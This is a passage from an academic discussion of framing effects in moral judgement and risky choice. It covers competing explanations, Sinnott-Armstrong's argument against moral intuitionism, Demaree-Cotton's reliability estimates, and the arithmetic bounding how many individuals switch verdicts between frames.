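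Simpler models did better. One gives an option +1 if its description mentions only the good part, −1 if it mentions only the bad part and 0 if it mentions both, and predicts that people favour the option with the higher score. The sure option scores +1 in the usual lives-saved version and −1 in the deaths version, while the gamble scores 0 in both. According to another model, fuzzy-trace theory, people reduce the numbers to their gist, so they prefer "some people will be saved" to "some will be saved or nobody will". Both models fit most of DeKay's results, but neither predicts the 10-point difference that remained when people saw complete descriptions of both options. DeKay could account for this difference by assuming that "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "nobody will be saved". He devised the model with this assumption after the experiment, though it also best fitted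 the data from an earlier study.

Under any of these explanations, the shift in judgement looks like an error, at least for people who think one programme is better than the other. They can work out by subtraction the part of the sure result that the description leaves out, and the reference point is not a fact about the disease.

### What the wording tells a listener

That verdict assumes that the two sentences tell a reader the same thing. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that logical equivalence does not guarantee this. They call two frames information-equivalent when a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker uses. They argue that only information-equivalent frames can show that a person who responds differently to them is irrational.

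Two ordinary descriptions of the same outcome often give a listener different information. People tend to describe a thing by whichever property is higher than they expected, so someone who calls a glass half full probably expected it to be emptier. Similarly, a listener who is told that 200 people will be saved under a programme can infer from the mention of survivors that 200 is a good number in the circumstances, and that the programme is probably a good one. Saying that 400 people will die under the same programme suggests the opposite.

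If framing works this way, people who are good at reading between the lines should be more susceptible to it. They should be less susceptible if it works through lapses of attention or reasoning. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, tested the prediction with sentences such as "girls do just as well as boys at math", which literally asserts equality but also makes boys the standard. In their first experiment, 597 Americans read a report saying either that girls do as well as boys or that boys do as well as girls, and then said which sex was naturally more skilled. Most of them later cited these sentences as an influence on their answer. Of those who did, 51% chose boys after reading the first wording and 29% after the second. Of those who did not, 77% and 35% chose boys.

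The participants also took a test about two invented peoples, in which they had to infer a journalist's beliefs from how he phrased such comparisons. Those whose answer followed the frame got 80% right, compared with 70% for the rest. Scores on two measures of reflective thinking did not predict who followed the frame. The link between test scores and following the frame also appeared in a second experiment, which used groups with no reputation for being good or bad at mathematics. This is only a correlation, and the framed question was about a fact rather than a value, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that framing works mainly on careless readers.

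A sensible inference can still lead to a false belief. The report on girls and boys described equal results, so it gave no support to either answer. In a framing experiment the researcher assigns the wording at random, so the wording is no evidence about the programmes. The participants don't know this, and it would be harsh to call them irrational for treating the experimenter like any other speaker. But their answers are weaker evidence about their values than the experimenter hoped, because one group expects the programme to be better than the other group does, and both may have the same standards for a good programme.

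David Mandel proposed a more specific misunderstanding in a 2014 paper. People often use a number to mean "at least that many". A man who tells a friend at a taxi rank that he has £20 may well have £30. If readers interpret the numbers this way, "200 people will be saved" means that the sure programme might save more than 200, while "400 people will die" means that it might save fewer than 200. It then makes sense for them to prefer the programme under the first wording.

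Mandel asked 147 people how they had understood the number in a similar problem. About 64% had read it as "at least" and 30% as exact, and he found a framing effect only among those who had read it as "at least". However, he asked after they had chosen, so some may have picked the reading that made their choice look sensible. In another experiment he added the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58% chose the sure programme when it was described in terms of lives saved and 26% when it was described in terms of deaths. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%.

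The gap had halved, but Mandel had only about 38 people in each group, so the difference could easily be chance. After his paper began circulating, Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the experiment with about 98 people per group and still found a strong framing effect. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had been using "exactly" in a yearly classroom version. Among 250 students over two years, 63% chose the certain option when it was described as saving exactly 200 people, and 25% chose it when it was described as letting exactly 400 die.

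In DeKay's experiment, a 10-point gap remained even with complete descriptions such as "200 people are saved and 400 people are not saved", which leave no room for more survivors. Some people surely read the numbers as minimums, but this can explain only part of the effect.

Incomplete descriptions may matter in trolley cases too. The usual text says that acting will kill one person and save five, but leaves readers to work out what happens if they do nothing. In *Judging the morality of utilitarian actions*, Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2016) gave 299 people either a text like this or one that also described the result of doing nothing. With the added description, the share choosing to save the five rose from 27% to 83%, and from 10% to 77% when saving them meant pushing someone.

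Kusev and colleagues conclude that partial descriptions made people irrational, meaning less likely to save the greater number. But they changed the question as well as the text. The first group had to say whether the act was appropriate, while the second chose between sacrificing one workman to save five and sacrificing five workmen to save one. Many people who refuse to push a man would deny that they are sacrificing the five. The second question describes leaving the five to die as the same kind of act as killing the one, but whether they are the same is a large part of what the trolley cases are about. The result shows that changing the description can greatly change judgements of these cases, but it doesn't show which description was fair.

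### Stable intuitions that contradict each other

Unlike the two explanations so far, which describe how a judgement comes to change, Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, suggests that in an important sense nothing changes. Psychologists used to group framing with priming, the supposed effect of incidental things such as a hot drink or a dirty desk on how people think, and took both as signs that judgements are unstable. Many of the priming results in social psychology then failed to replicate, while framing effects held up. Knobe concludes that framing needs an explanation that doesn't make people's minds so easily influenced.

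He proposes that people hold several intuitions that are each stable but cannot all be true. About the disease problem he reports three of his own:

- In the lives-saved version, the right choice is the sure programme.
- In the deaths version, the right choice is the gamble.
- The right choice cannot differ between the two versions.

Knobe has all three intuitions at once, even while thinking about the conflict between them. He compares this to a visual illusion that persists after the viewer has measured the lines. On his account, each wording prompts its own intuition, so an experiment that shows each person one wording records only the intuition prompted by that wording.

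Many philosophical problems arise from conflicting intuitions. Suppose two drivers are equally careless and one of them hits a child. Most people feel that this driver deserves much more blame than the other, who deserves rather little, but also that luck alone cannot change what someone deserves. Philosophers don't generally call these intuitions unstable, and have argued for decades about how to reconcile them.

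Knobe offers the proposal as a first step and supports it mostly with his own experience of the cases. It would help to know how many people feel drawn to both answers when they see both wordings together. Replying to a reader, he says the key question is whether a frame temporarily puts people into a way of thinking that hides the alternatives, or whether they can feel the conflict in a single moment. His picture also needs qualifying, because people reverse some verdicts from one week to the next even when the wording stays the same. At least some judgements about hard cases are therefore unstable in the ordinary sense.

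If Knobe is right, people still make an error, but it lies in their intuitions as a whole. They make it even if they only ever see one wording, and careful attention would not remove it, just as looking harder does not remove a visual illusion.

Alex Wiegmann and Michael Waldmann's 2014 theory of order effects explains how one case might call up an intuition about another. They suggest that people picture a dilemma as a small causal diagram. In Switch, two paths lead from the lever, one to the rescue of the five and one to the death of the man on the side track. In Footbridge, a single path leads from the push to the man's death and then to the rescue. Someone who has just judged Footbridge has been attending to the link between the act and its victim, so they notice the same link in Switch and judge turning the lever more harshly. When Switch comes first, opinions of pushing the man don't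 change, because Footbridge has no counterpart to the path that makes Switch seem acceptable, which saves the five without passing through the victim.

According to the theory, a judgement carries over only if the second case contains the feature that the first one highlighted and people normally judge the two cases differently. Together these conditions predict the one-way effect that researchers keep finding. They don't explain Troop and Lagnado's shipwreck cases as well, because there reading about a lottery moved people's verdict on the secret killing further from their verdict on the lottery.

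Thinking about Footbridge may either improve or distort a person's judgement of Switch. It reminds them that turning the lever kills a man, which may help them judge better if they had not been thinking about him. But the reminder may also lead them to give his death too much weight. The causal diagram explains why their judgement changed, but it doesn't show what that judgement should be.

### Preferences that people construct when asked

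All three explanations so far credit people with values or intuitions that they hold before anyone asks. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic came to doubt this after studying gambles. In the early 1970s they ran an experiment at a Las Vegas casino that included this pair of bets:

- Bet A: an 11 in 12 chance to win 12 chips, and a 1 in 12 chance to lose 24.
- Bet B: a 2 in 12 chance to win 79 chips, and a 10 in 12 chance to lose 5.

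Each bet is worth 9 chips on average. Lichtenstein and Slovic asked people which bet they would rather play and, separately, what price they would want for each. Most people who chose A still put a higher price on B. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that pricing a bet draws attention to the amounts of money, where B's 79 chips stand out, while choosing between bets gives more weight to the chance of winning. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding but reproduced it.

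A person who prefers A when asked one way and B when asked another, with the same facts each time, may have had no earlier preference for either method to reveal. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people often construct a preference while answering, using whatever the question makes prominent. Wording would affect moral judgements in the same way. Few people have an opinion about sure and risky rescues before a psychologist asks for one, so the word "saved" or "die" in the question can influence the opinion they form.

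In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec reported a more extreme case. They showed students products such as wine, chocolates and a computer keyboard, and asked whether they would buy each one for the last two digits of their social security number in dollars. Then they asked for the most each student would pay. Students with numbers in the upper half offered between 57% and 107% more than those in the lower half, depending on the product. Yet almost everyone offered more for the better wine than for the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues called this "coherent arbitrariness", because people ranked the products sensibly but had hardly any idea what any of them was worth in dollars.

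Other researchers have had mixed results with arbitrary anchors. In 2010 Bergman and colleagues found the effect again in Sweden, though it was weaker in people who scored higher on a test of cognitive ability. Two years later Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found little or no effect on the prices people put on goods and lotteries. In 2014 Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated another of the original experiments, in which people named a price for listening to an unpleasant noise. The effect was much smaller and not statistically significant. In 2020 Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof used a bottle of wine and an openly random price, and found no effect in a large sample. The doubling of prices in the original classroom experiment was probably exceptional.

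These failures matter for the comparison with Sher and McKenzie's explanation. People have no reason to infer anything about a wine from a social security number, so a strong and reliable effect of such numbers would show that values can change when there is nothing to infer. The evidence for that effect is now fairly weak. Preference reversals are stronger evidence that people construct their preferences, although they concern bets and prices, and applying them to moral judgements takes a further step.

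A moral realist can hold that an answer is mistaken even if the person formed it only when asked. If correctness depends instead on the person's own attitudes, they may have had no earlier attitude for either answer to be wrong about. Their only mistake would then be to believe that the answer was what they had thought all along.

### Bermúdez on rational framing

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argued in *Rational Framing Effects* (2022) that a person can know that two descriptions fit the same act, value it differently under each, and still be rational. His main example comes from Greek tragedy. Agamemnon must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis or his fleet will not sail for Troy. He would rather follow Artemis's will than fail his ships and his men, but he would rather fail them than murder his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter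 are the same act.

This combination is irrational under standard decision theory, because it ranks one act both above and below the same alternative. Bermúdez replies that each description brings out real reasons that the other leaves in the background. A father who saw only a religious duty, or only a murder, would understand his situation less well than Agamemnon does. Thinking through a hard, many-sided case includes considering the act under several descriptions, and the valuations that come with those descriptions can conflict without any mistake in reasoning.

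How to interpret a change in judgement depends largely on whether the two descriptions count as frames at all. Kühberger separates emphasis framing, which highlights different aspects of an issue, from equivalency framing, which describes the same aspect in two ways. "Murdering his daughter" mentions a relationship that "following Artemis's will" leaves out. Kühberger thinks it would be much harder to defend different preferences for a project with a 70% chance of success and one with a 30% chance of failure. In *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, Mandel (2022) finds Bermúdez's case unconvincing and complains that Bermúdez barely discusses whether the frames in the experiments are equivalent. If they are not, Mandel argues, the experiments don't show whether people are rational.

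On a more charitable reading, Agamemnon may have no overall preference between sacrificing his daughter and failing his fleet, because he has strong reasons on both sides and has not yet settled which matter more. In *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects*, Sher and McKenzie (2022) point out that the rule that preferences should not change with the description presupposes complete preferences, meaning that for any two options a person either prefers one or is indifferent. They doubt that rationality requires this. If it does not, someone with no settled ranking can respond to a frame without contradicting their own preferences.

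Other critics accept his conclusion but think he applied it too narrowly. Levy (2022), in *Framing provides reasons*, treats a frame as implicit testimony, which a rational listener should respond to like any other advice. *Even simple framing effects are rational* (2022) makes a similar case from the ordinary principles people use to understand one another. Żuradzki (2022), in *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons*, argues that even in many of the classic experiments, people may be responding to reasons, including moral ones.

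Bermúdez gives a good reason to look at an act under more than one description before judging it. He gives less support for letting the final verdict depend on which description a person happened to hear. Agamemnon has both descriptions in view, whereas a student who reads only about lives saved has had no chance to weigh what the other wording would have brought out. Levy's defence of framing as implicit advice does cover that student, but the advice is only as reliable as the person giving it. For example, a hospital that wants to sell an operation will quote the survival rate rather than the death rate.

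### What each explanation would recommend

If wording changes people's judgements by shifting their reference point, researchers can describe the whole outcome, both survivors and deaths, or estimate how much the wording moved the answers and subtract that amount. If people are instead drawing inferences from the wording, complete descriptions still help, but it also makes sense to tell them who chose the words and why, or that a computer chose them at random. Subtracting the estimated effect would be risky in this case because it could remove a response to something the person had good reason to believe.

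Neither measure would do much about stable intuitions that contradict each other. Someone who has them needs to see both versions side by side, and needs an argument to decide which intuition to give up. If people construct their answers, the best course is to improve the conditions in which they do so, by giving them more time, asking in more than one way and letting them compare the results. Calculation is least useful under this last explanation, because it is meant to recover a judgement by removing the effects of the wording, and there may never have been one. For some choices, neither option may be better, and the two may not be equally good either.

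The experiments suggest that several of these processes operate together. In DeKay's data, completing the descriptions removed more than half of the usual framing effect but not all of it, so addressing only one cause will probably leave some of the effect.

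## How many judgements a frame decides, and whether that discredits intuition

Some philosophers argue that framing effects leave moral intuitions with no justification of their own. Whether they are right depends partly on how often framing changes a person's verdict. Experiments that show each person only one frame do not measure this directly.

### Sinnott-Armstrong's argument

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong published the best-known argument of this kind in 2008. He aimed it at moral intuitionism, the view that some moral judgements are justified without support from other beliefs. Intuitionists explain this justification in different ways. William Tolhurst thinks an intuition is justified if it strikes a person as true and they have no reason to think it false. Russ Shafer-Landau looks for a reliable process behind it, and Robert Audi for a certain kind of reflection. As Demaree-Cotton points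 out, the argument threatens all of these views if it works. It has five steps:

1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances where those intuitions are unreliable, and they ought to know this, the intuitions are not justified without confirmation by inference.
2. Moral intuitions that are subject to framing effects are unreliable in those circumstances.
3. Moral intuitions are subject to framing effects in many circumstances.
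4. People ought to know that step 3 is true.
5. So in those circumstances, moral intuitions are not justified without confirmation by inference.

If the conclusion is correct, any particular intuition may still be true, but it needs to be checked against something else, like the reading of a thermometer that sometimes sticks. The argument includes the fourth step because, on some theories, unreliability removes a person's justification only if they know about it or ought to.

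Sinnott-Armstrong also concludes more broadly that the experiments give informed people reason to assign a large probability of error to moral intuitions in general. The early evidence was less sweeping. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) found that the order of dilemmas changed people's answers in one series, but had no major effect in two series that used other kinds of dilemma. They wrote that framing effects were not always large and did not always appear. Such evidence supports the third step, but the second step needs more, because an intuition can be subject to framing effects and still stay the same under nearly every change of frame.

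### Demaree-Cotton's estimate

Demaree-Cotton accepts the first step and amends the next two. Few philosophers think a source of belief has to be perfect, since people sometimes see things wrongly and are still justified in believing most of what they see. She therefore proposes that moral intuitions are unreliable when a frame is sufficiently likely to determine them. In her sense, a frame determines someone's judgement if changing only the frame would have led them to make an incompatible judgement. The third step then becomes the claim that frames are sufficiently likely to determine intuitions in many circumstances, which requires an estimate of how likely they are to do so.

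Sinnott-Armstrong did not commit to a cut-off for how much error is too much. He did think that a process is unreliable if it is wrong at least half the time, and that a belief is unjustified if it is reasonable to put its chance of being false as high as 45%. Demaree-Cotton objects that he never worked out how likely frames are to change a verdict, although his argument depends on it.

She estimates this by subtracting the percentage of people who give a verdict under one frame from the percentage who give it under the other. Her worked example is a 1996 experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron. In their story, Nick is selling a 1984 Mazda with 40,000 miles. He knows that a third of the cars from that year break down at 50,000 miles. When a buyer called Kathy asks which year had the defect, he lies and says it was 1983. Participants read three versions, in which Kathy was a stranger,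 an acquaintance or a friend, and rated Nick's behaviour in each from 0 (morally neutral) to 100 (the most immoral thing a person could do).

Of the people who read the stranger version first, 88% rated the lie as worse when Kathy was a friend, compared with 66% of those who read the friend version first. Demaree-Cotton concludes from this gap of 22 percentage points that order had a 22% chance of determining a given person's judgement and a 78% chance of not doing so.

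She made the same calculation for 30 statistically significant framing effects from several studies, most of them order effects. On average, about 80% of judgements would have stayed the same, with a range from 60% to 96%. Including the comparisons that found no significant effect would have raised the average. She thinks 80% is probably enough for some initial justification, which later evidence could still overturn, but she admits she is not very sure where the threshold is.

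Four of the 30 figures were below 70%. Three came from one study with only 25 people in each group. The fourth came from an experiment that changed the person facing the dilemma from "Jim" to "you". Demaree-Cotton doubts that this changes only the framing, because readers know things about their own motives and abilities that they don't know about Jim's.

The average also hides large differences between people who gave different verdicts. Suppose that order only ever moved people in one direction in the car sale. Of every 100 people who read the friend version first, 34 found the two lies equally bad, and 22 of those 34 would have answered differently in the other order. The chance that order determined the verdict of someone in this group is therefore about 65%. For someone who also read the friend version first but thought the lie to the friend was worse, the chance is zero. Demaree-Cotton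 mentions this complication but defends the average because people outside a laboratory rarely know which frame they have met. That is often true, but people who learn afterwards which frame they saw can make a better estimate than the average.

### What group percentages can show

The switching share is the proportion of people whose verdict would differ between the two frames. It equals the difference between the two percentages only if nobody switches in the opposite direction. Otherwise, as with the disease problem, the percentages give only a range for it. That range and the error rates that follow from it are this report's own calculations, not results from the experiments.

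Let p be the share of people who give a certain verdict under the first frame, and q the share who give it under the second. Let a be the share who would give it under both. Then p − a would give it only under the first frame and q − a only under the second, so the switching share is p + q − 2a. Two facts limit the size of a:

- It can't be larger than p or q. The switching share is therefore at least the difference between them, |p − q|.
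- It can't be below zero, and if p and q add up to more than 1, it can't be below p + q − 1, because the two groups then have to overlap. The switching share is therefore at most p + q or 2 − p − q, whichever is smaller.

This assumes that the two groups of participants were alike and that the percentages are exact. Small samples make the percentages less certain, which widens the range further. The table gives the range for the car sale, the disease problem and two questions about Footbridge from the 2008 study by Lanteri and colleagues.

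| Verdict | Share under each frame | Switching share | Half the switching share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying to a friend is worse (car sale) | 88% and 66% | 22% to 46% | 11% to 23% |
| Favours the sure programme (disease problem) | 72% and 22% | 50% to 94% | 25% to 47% |
| Pushing the man is acceptable (Footbridge) | 46% and 48% | 2% to 94% | 1% to 47% |
| Pushing the man is obligatory (Footbridge) | 3% and 7% | 4% to 10% | 2% to 5% |

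The third row shows the most serious problem with drawing conclusions about individuals from group data. The two percentages are almost identical, and the study counts as having found no effect of order on this question. But it is arithmetically possible that 94% of people would switch, in nearly equal numbers each way. The fourth row is much more informative because hardly anyone gave the verdict in either order, so few people could be switching.

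A frame is unlikely to push half the population one way and half the other, so the top of the range is usually implausible. But frames do sometimes have opposite effects on different people. In 2013 Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich asked whether someone is obliged to shoot one captive to save the others. Among non-philosophers, 19% said yes when the story was about "you" and 53% when it was about "Jim". Among philosophers, the figures were 36% and 9%. An experiment with equal numbers of each group would have found about 28% and 31%, which looks like almost no effect, although at least 27% of the philosophers and 34% of the others would have answered differently under the other wording.

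### From switching to error

If exactly one of the two verdicts is right and a person is equally likely to see either frame, the expected error rate is at least half the switching share. Someone who switches is right under one frame and wrong under the other, so they have a 50% chance of error. Someone who gives the same answer under both frames is either always right or always wrong. The expected error rate across everyone is therefore half the switching share plus the share of people who are wrong under both frames.

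For the car sale, this means that switching alone produces an error rate of between 11% and 23%. As Andow notes in his 2016 paper, evidence of framing effects alone could never show that intuitions are right less than half the time. Even if everybody switched, the resulting error rate would be only 50%. For switching alone to produce the 45% error rate in Sinnott-Armstrong's example, 90% of people would have to switch. The largest gap between two frames in Demaree-Cotton's table was 40 points, which guarantees an error rate of only 20%.

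These figures also show that it is misleading to call intuitions 80% reliable, as Demaree-Cotton sometimes does. If 20% of people switch, the switching accounts for an error rate of 10%, not 20%. The other 80% are consistent, but as Andow also warns, that does not make them reliable.

Both assumptions can fail. In the disease problem, the two programmes might be equally good, in which case a switcher may have made no mistake. But in the car sale, the lie to the friend is either worse or not worse, so one of the answers must be right if such judgements can be right at all. Frames also don't turn up equally often in ordinary life. If a charity describes a programme in terms of lives saved nine times out of ten, a switcher who hears about it only from that charity is wrong either 10% or 90% of the time, depending on which wording leads to the right answer. Someone who denies that moral judgements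 are true or false can't speak of error here, but Sinnott-Armstrong suggests that they could still call the process unacceptable.

When people disagree, some of them must be wrong, even if framing has no effect. If lying to a friend really is worse, 12% of the people who saw the cases in one order were wrong and 34% in the other, an average of 23%. If it is not worse, the average is 77%. The averages would be the same if order had no effect and 77% of each group judged lying to a friend worse. An intuitionist can respond to ordinary disagreement by saying that the other people are mistaken. This is harder to say when framing changes people's verdicts, because an intuitionist who has seen only one frame may well be one of the people who would have switched.

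### The criticism of the 80% figure

In their meta-analysis, McDonald and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong, object that Demaree-Cotton's estimate leaves out many published studies. They also argue that a difference between two groups does not give the chance that a frame determines a randomly chosen person's judgement, and that it hides differences between people and between types of judgement. They conclude that moral intuitions are less reliable than she suggests.

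The statistical objection is sound, as the ranges in the table show. The complaint about missing studies is partly a dispute over what counts as a moral judgement. Demaree-Cotton left out the disease problem because participants say which programme they favour, which she thinks may differ from what they would judge morally right. McDonald and colleagues include it, and it supplies most of their data. They also wrongly describe her survey as mainly about valence framing, since none of the results in her table comes from describing an outcome by its good or bad side.

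Their own averages also don't show more switching than hers. The gap they found between the two wordings equals roughly 24 percentage points, or 11 after correction for missing studies, and her average was about 20. Each figure is the minimum share of people whose answers switch with the wording. If answers split evenly overall, the maximum is 100% in each case, so the averages can't show which side is right about individuals.

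Two years earlier, McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, had responded to the philosopher Joshua May, who argued that framing effects change only a minority of moral judgements, and only in small ways. They disputed his estimates and added that framing effects would be a problem for moral judgements even if he were right. This second claim shifts the question from how many judgements framing changes to how much error is tolerable, which depends on values as well as evidence.

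### Asking the same people twice

Researchers can measure the share of judgements that switch with the frame by showing the same people both frames. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did this in 2021 for four types of moral framing effect, and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgements. This is a more modest conclusion than the one Sinnott-Armstrong drew in 2008, which was about moral intuitions in general.

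Experiments on a related question show how far the gap between two cases can differ from the share of people who change their answer. In *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?*, Andow (2017) asked 204 people in the United Kingdom about both Switch and a version of Footbridge. One question was whether the fact that an innocent bystander would die counted against acting. About 71% agreed for Switch and 79% for Footbridge, a gap of some 8 points, but 17% of participants gave different answers in the two cases, so around 12% changed in one direction and 5% in the other. When the question was whether saving five people counted in favour of acting, the gap was about 16 points and 20% changed their answer, almost all in the same direction.

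These figures suggest that, even within one experiment, subtraction can estimate the switching share fairly well for one question and give half the true share for another. They do not measure framing, because Switch and Footbridge are different cases, not two frames of one case.

Testing the same people twice also creates a problem, because people change some of their verdicts even when the frame stays the same. This instability does not seem limited to dilemmas about killing one person to save five. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that answers to two questionnaires about general moral values were about as stable as judgements of such dilemmas.

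A within-subjects experiment on framing needs a comparison group that sees the same frame both times, because some people change their verdict by chance. Suppose that 30% of people change their verdict when the frame changes, and 10% do when it stays the same. Subtracting gives 20%, which understates the frame's effect because some people whom the frame moves also change by chance, and the two changes cancel out. If chance changes are independent of the frame's effect, the share of people whom the frame moves is (0.30 − 0.10) ÷ (1 − 2 × 0.10), or 25%. In practice the two are probably related, since a person with no settled view is likely to be more open to both.

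Whether to make this allowance depends on the purpose. A researcher measuring the effect of a frame has to remove the chance changes. For someone deciding how far to trust a moral judgement, chance changes matter as much as the framing effect, because a person who reverses a verdict for no reason is wrong on one of the two occasions. Removing them lowers the estimated effect of framing but doesn't show that the judgements are more reliable.

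The averages also don't show how susceptibility to framing varies between people. A switching share of 20% could mean that each person's judgement has a 20% chance of depending on the frame, or that a fifth of people follow the frame every time and the rest never do. Demaree-Cotton finds the second possibility more disturbing, because she might accept being misled 20% of the time but not a 20% chance of being misled every time. She thinks the truth lies in between, based on research on framing outside ethics. Some traits seem to protect people from some kinds of frame, but nobody is immune to all of them.

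### Judgements that change only in strength

Andow (2016) argues that a frame can matter even when it doesn't change the verdict. He imagines two people, John and Jane, who both think that it is wrong to claim benefits without a legal right to them and that the state should help people with certain disabilities. John feels strongly about the first and weakly about the second, while Jane feels the reverse. They have the same intuitions, but they will probably design very different benefits systems. If a frame can alter the strength of an intuition, it can therefore alter the theory that someone builds from it.

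The effect of a frame may also outlast the frame. In another of Andow's examples, a student attends a class on climate change and future generations right after one on reproductive ethics, every week for a term. If this order weakens the student's intuitions about what people owe to future generations, the student may dismiss certain arguments, choose different essay topics and end up with a different research career.

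The evidence he gives is weaker than the examples. He cites three studies in which a frame moved average ratings by a moderate or large amount. In one, the effect of order on four trolley cases ranged from d = 0.74 to d = 0.95. But in three of those cases the average crossed the midpoint of the scale, for instance from 4.08 to 2.68 on a scale from 1 to 6, as one would expect if many people changed their verdict and not just how strongly they held it. The average also crossed the midpoint in the second study. In the third, participants rated how much control the person in the story had over the outcome, which is not a moral question. So the studies show that frames move ratings, but they don't isolate changes in how strongly people hold a moral verdict.

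The logical point still holds, because anyone who weighs one intuition against another relies on how strong each one is. Andow suggests that philosophers could count only which way an intuition points and ignore how strong it feels. He doubts that they could fully do this, since they seem to do much of the weighing without noticing. Counting only directions would also leave some dilemmas undecided. In Footbridge, for example, most people feel that saving five lives favours pushing the man and that killing him counts against it, so the count would be tied.

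### Judgements about what counts for and against

Intuitionists can also defend their view by no longer relying on intuitive verdicts about whole cases. W. D. Ross, the most influential intuitionist of the twentieth century, thought that the self-evident truths were about what counts for or against an act, such as that breaking a promise counts against it, and not about what ought to be done in a difficult situation. The philosopher Philip Stratton-Lake suggests that these judgements would stay the same in the framing experiments. People who disagree about pushing the man should still agree that his death counts against it, whatever they have read beforehand.

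Andow tested this prediction in six experiments with almost 1,400 people in all. In one, he reran the disease problem. As usual, the wording had a large effect on the choice, with 66% choosing the sure programme when they read about lives saved and 20% when they read about deaths. The judgements of relevance changed much less. The share who agreed that saving 200 people counted in favour of the sure programme was 87% with the first wording and 90% with the second. The share who agreed that the loss of the other 400 counted against it rose from 74% to 92% when the wording changed from "not being saved" to "dying".

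The order of the cases also had some influence. In the last experiment, 93% of people who judged Switch first agreed that saving five lives was at least one moral reason to divert the trolley, compared with 75% of those who had first read about pushing a man off a bridge. Across the six experiments, between 6% and 40% of people rejected statements that Ross would have regarded as obvious. Andow cautiously concludes that the burden of proof now lies with the critics, but that the results are not a triumphant defence of intuitionism.

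Some of these participants may have misunderstood the question. Someone who thinks pushing the man is wrong may hear "counts in favour of pushing him" as a suggestion that it would be right. Dabbagh (2021), in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, repeated two of the experiments with 826 people, giving some the original questions and others a clearer version. Participants with the clearer version first said what the person in the story should do, so that they could give their overall verdict before judging each consideration. They read an explanation that every option has good and bad aspects, with a request to evaluate each aspect "on its own", and could answer only "agree" or "disagree".

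| | Original questions | Clearer questions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the statements, first experiment | 70% | 90% |
| Agreed with the statements, second experiment | 66% | 87% |
| Agreed that saving five counts for acting in Switch, with Switch first | 91% | 95% |
| The same, with Switch after Footbridge | 62% | 93% |

With the clearer questions, the effect of order disappeared. About as many people agreed with the moral statements as correctly answered a simple puzzle about which of three men was the shortest. The share of people who contradicted themselves by treating the same consideration differently in the two cases fell from 23% to 10% in the first experiment and from 26% to 12% in the second.

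This is good evidence that misunderstanding caused much of the disagreement. It is less clear how much moral insight the new answers express. Each revised statement first described the death as "a negative aspect" of the act, or the rescue as a positive one, and then added that it counted against or in favour of acting. Dabbagh acknowledges that people might have been agreeing mainly with the first part. The instructions also included a practice question about buying a watch, which showed participants how to separate the good and bad aspects of a choice. This taught them, before they reached the trolley case, the way of thinking that the experiment was meant to detect.

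Even if judgements of relevance are secure, people still have to judge how much each consideration counts before they can decide. In the disease problem, most people under either wording accepted that the survivors counted in favour of the sure programme and the deaths against it, yet the share choosing that programme differed by 46 percentage points between the wordings. Andow's worry about strength therefore still applies to actual decisions. This fits Ross's view that no one can know what they ought to do overall. An intuitionist who follows him can keep a list of self-evident considerations, but has to admit that intuition gives no such certainty about most actual decisions.

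### Firm convictions

In reply to Sinnott-Armstrong, Shafer-Landau insisted that no change of wording or context would alter his belief that it is wrong to deliberately torture, humiliate and rape a child. Nobody has tested this, but it is hard to believe that he is mistaken.

If 99% of people condemn an act under each of two frames, at most 2% can be switching their answers between frames. Group percentages alone can rule out a large effect on individuals only when verdicts are nearly unanimous. Demaree-Cotton writes that, outside ethics, framing effects are weaker or absent when people have strong attitudes, as they do about abortion, or when the thing they are judging is extremely good or bad. The dilemmas in the experiments are bizarre, and researchers chose many of them because the right answer is hard to see. The share of people who switch in trolley cases is therefore a poor estimate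 of the share who switch in moral judgements generally, and probably too high.

The car sale shows that order can affect judgements about ordinary cases too. Lying about a defect to sell a car is a familiar kind of wrong, yet order moved answers by 22 points. But those answers were to a subtle question, whether the same lie is worse when the victim is a friend, and the shift does not show that anyone stopped thinking the lie was wrong. Andow expects comparisons like this to be more resistant to order than exact ratings of single cases, so he suspects that the 80% average is somewhat too favourable.

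Feeling sure of a judgement does not guarantee that framing won't affect it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that, for the types of case they tested, order and framing effects were no smaller among philosophers who reported having a stable opinion on the issue beforehand. Other researchers have found that people tend to be more confident about cases where verdicts are stable. As Andow points out, this shows that confidence helps to identify the stable cases. It does not show that frames have no effect on the strength of a confident judgement.

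Sinnott-Armstrong could reply that Shafer-Landau still seems to be relying on an inference if he trusts his belief about torture because experiments, or the agreement of other people, show that such beliefs resist framing. Demaree-Cotton answers that this confuses the belief that torturing the child is wrong with the belief that the first belief is justified. Evidence about framing supports the second belief by removing a reason for doubt, but nobody could infer the wrongness of torture from facts about framing experiments. Similarly, a woman who checks that the lights in a shop are not tinted still knows that a dress is red by looking at it.

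This answer seems right but limited. It preserves the idea that an intuition can be justified without an argument for it, but someone who knows about framing needs some reason to think that a particular intuition resists it. Shafer-Landau can easily give such a reason for the intuition about torturing a child, but it is much harder to give one for the contested cases on which people most want guidance.

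### Several frames at once

An experiment normally varies one thing at a time. In ordinary life, the wording of a case, the case heard before it and the point of view from which it is told could each change a person's verdict. If each frame had an independent 20% chance of changing the verdict, the chance that at least one would do so would be 36% for two frames, 49% for three and 67% for five. Demaree-Cotton raises this objection to her own argument and replies that nobody had tested how such frames combine. In 2021, McDonald and colleagues still described this as an open question and said that the effects of different kinds of frame might add up or even multiply.

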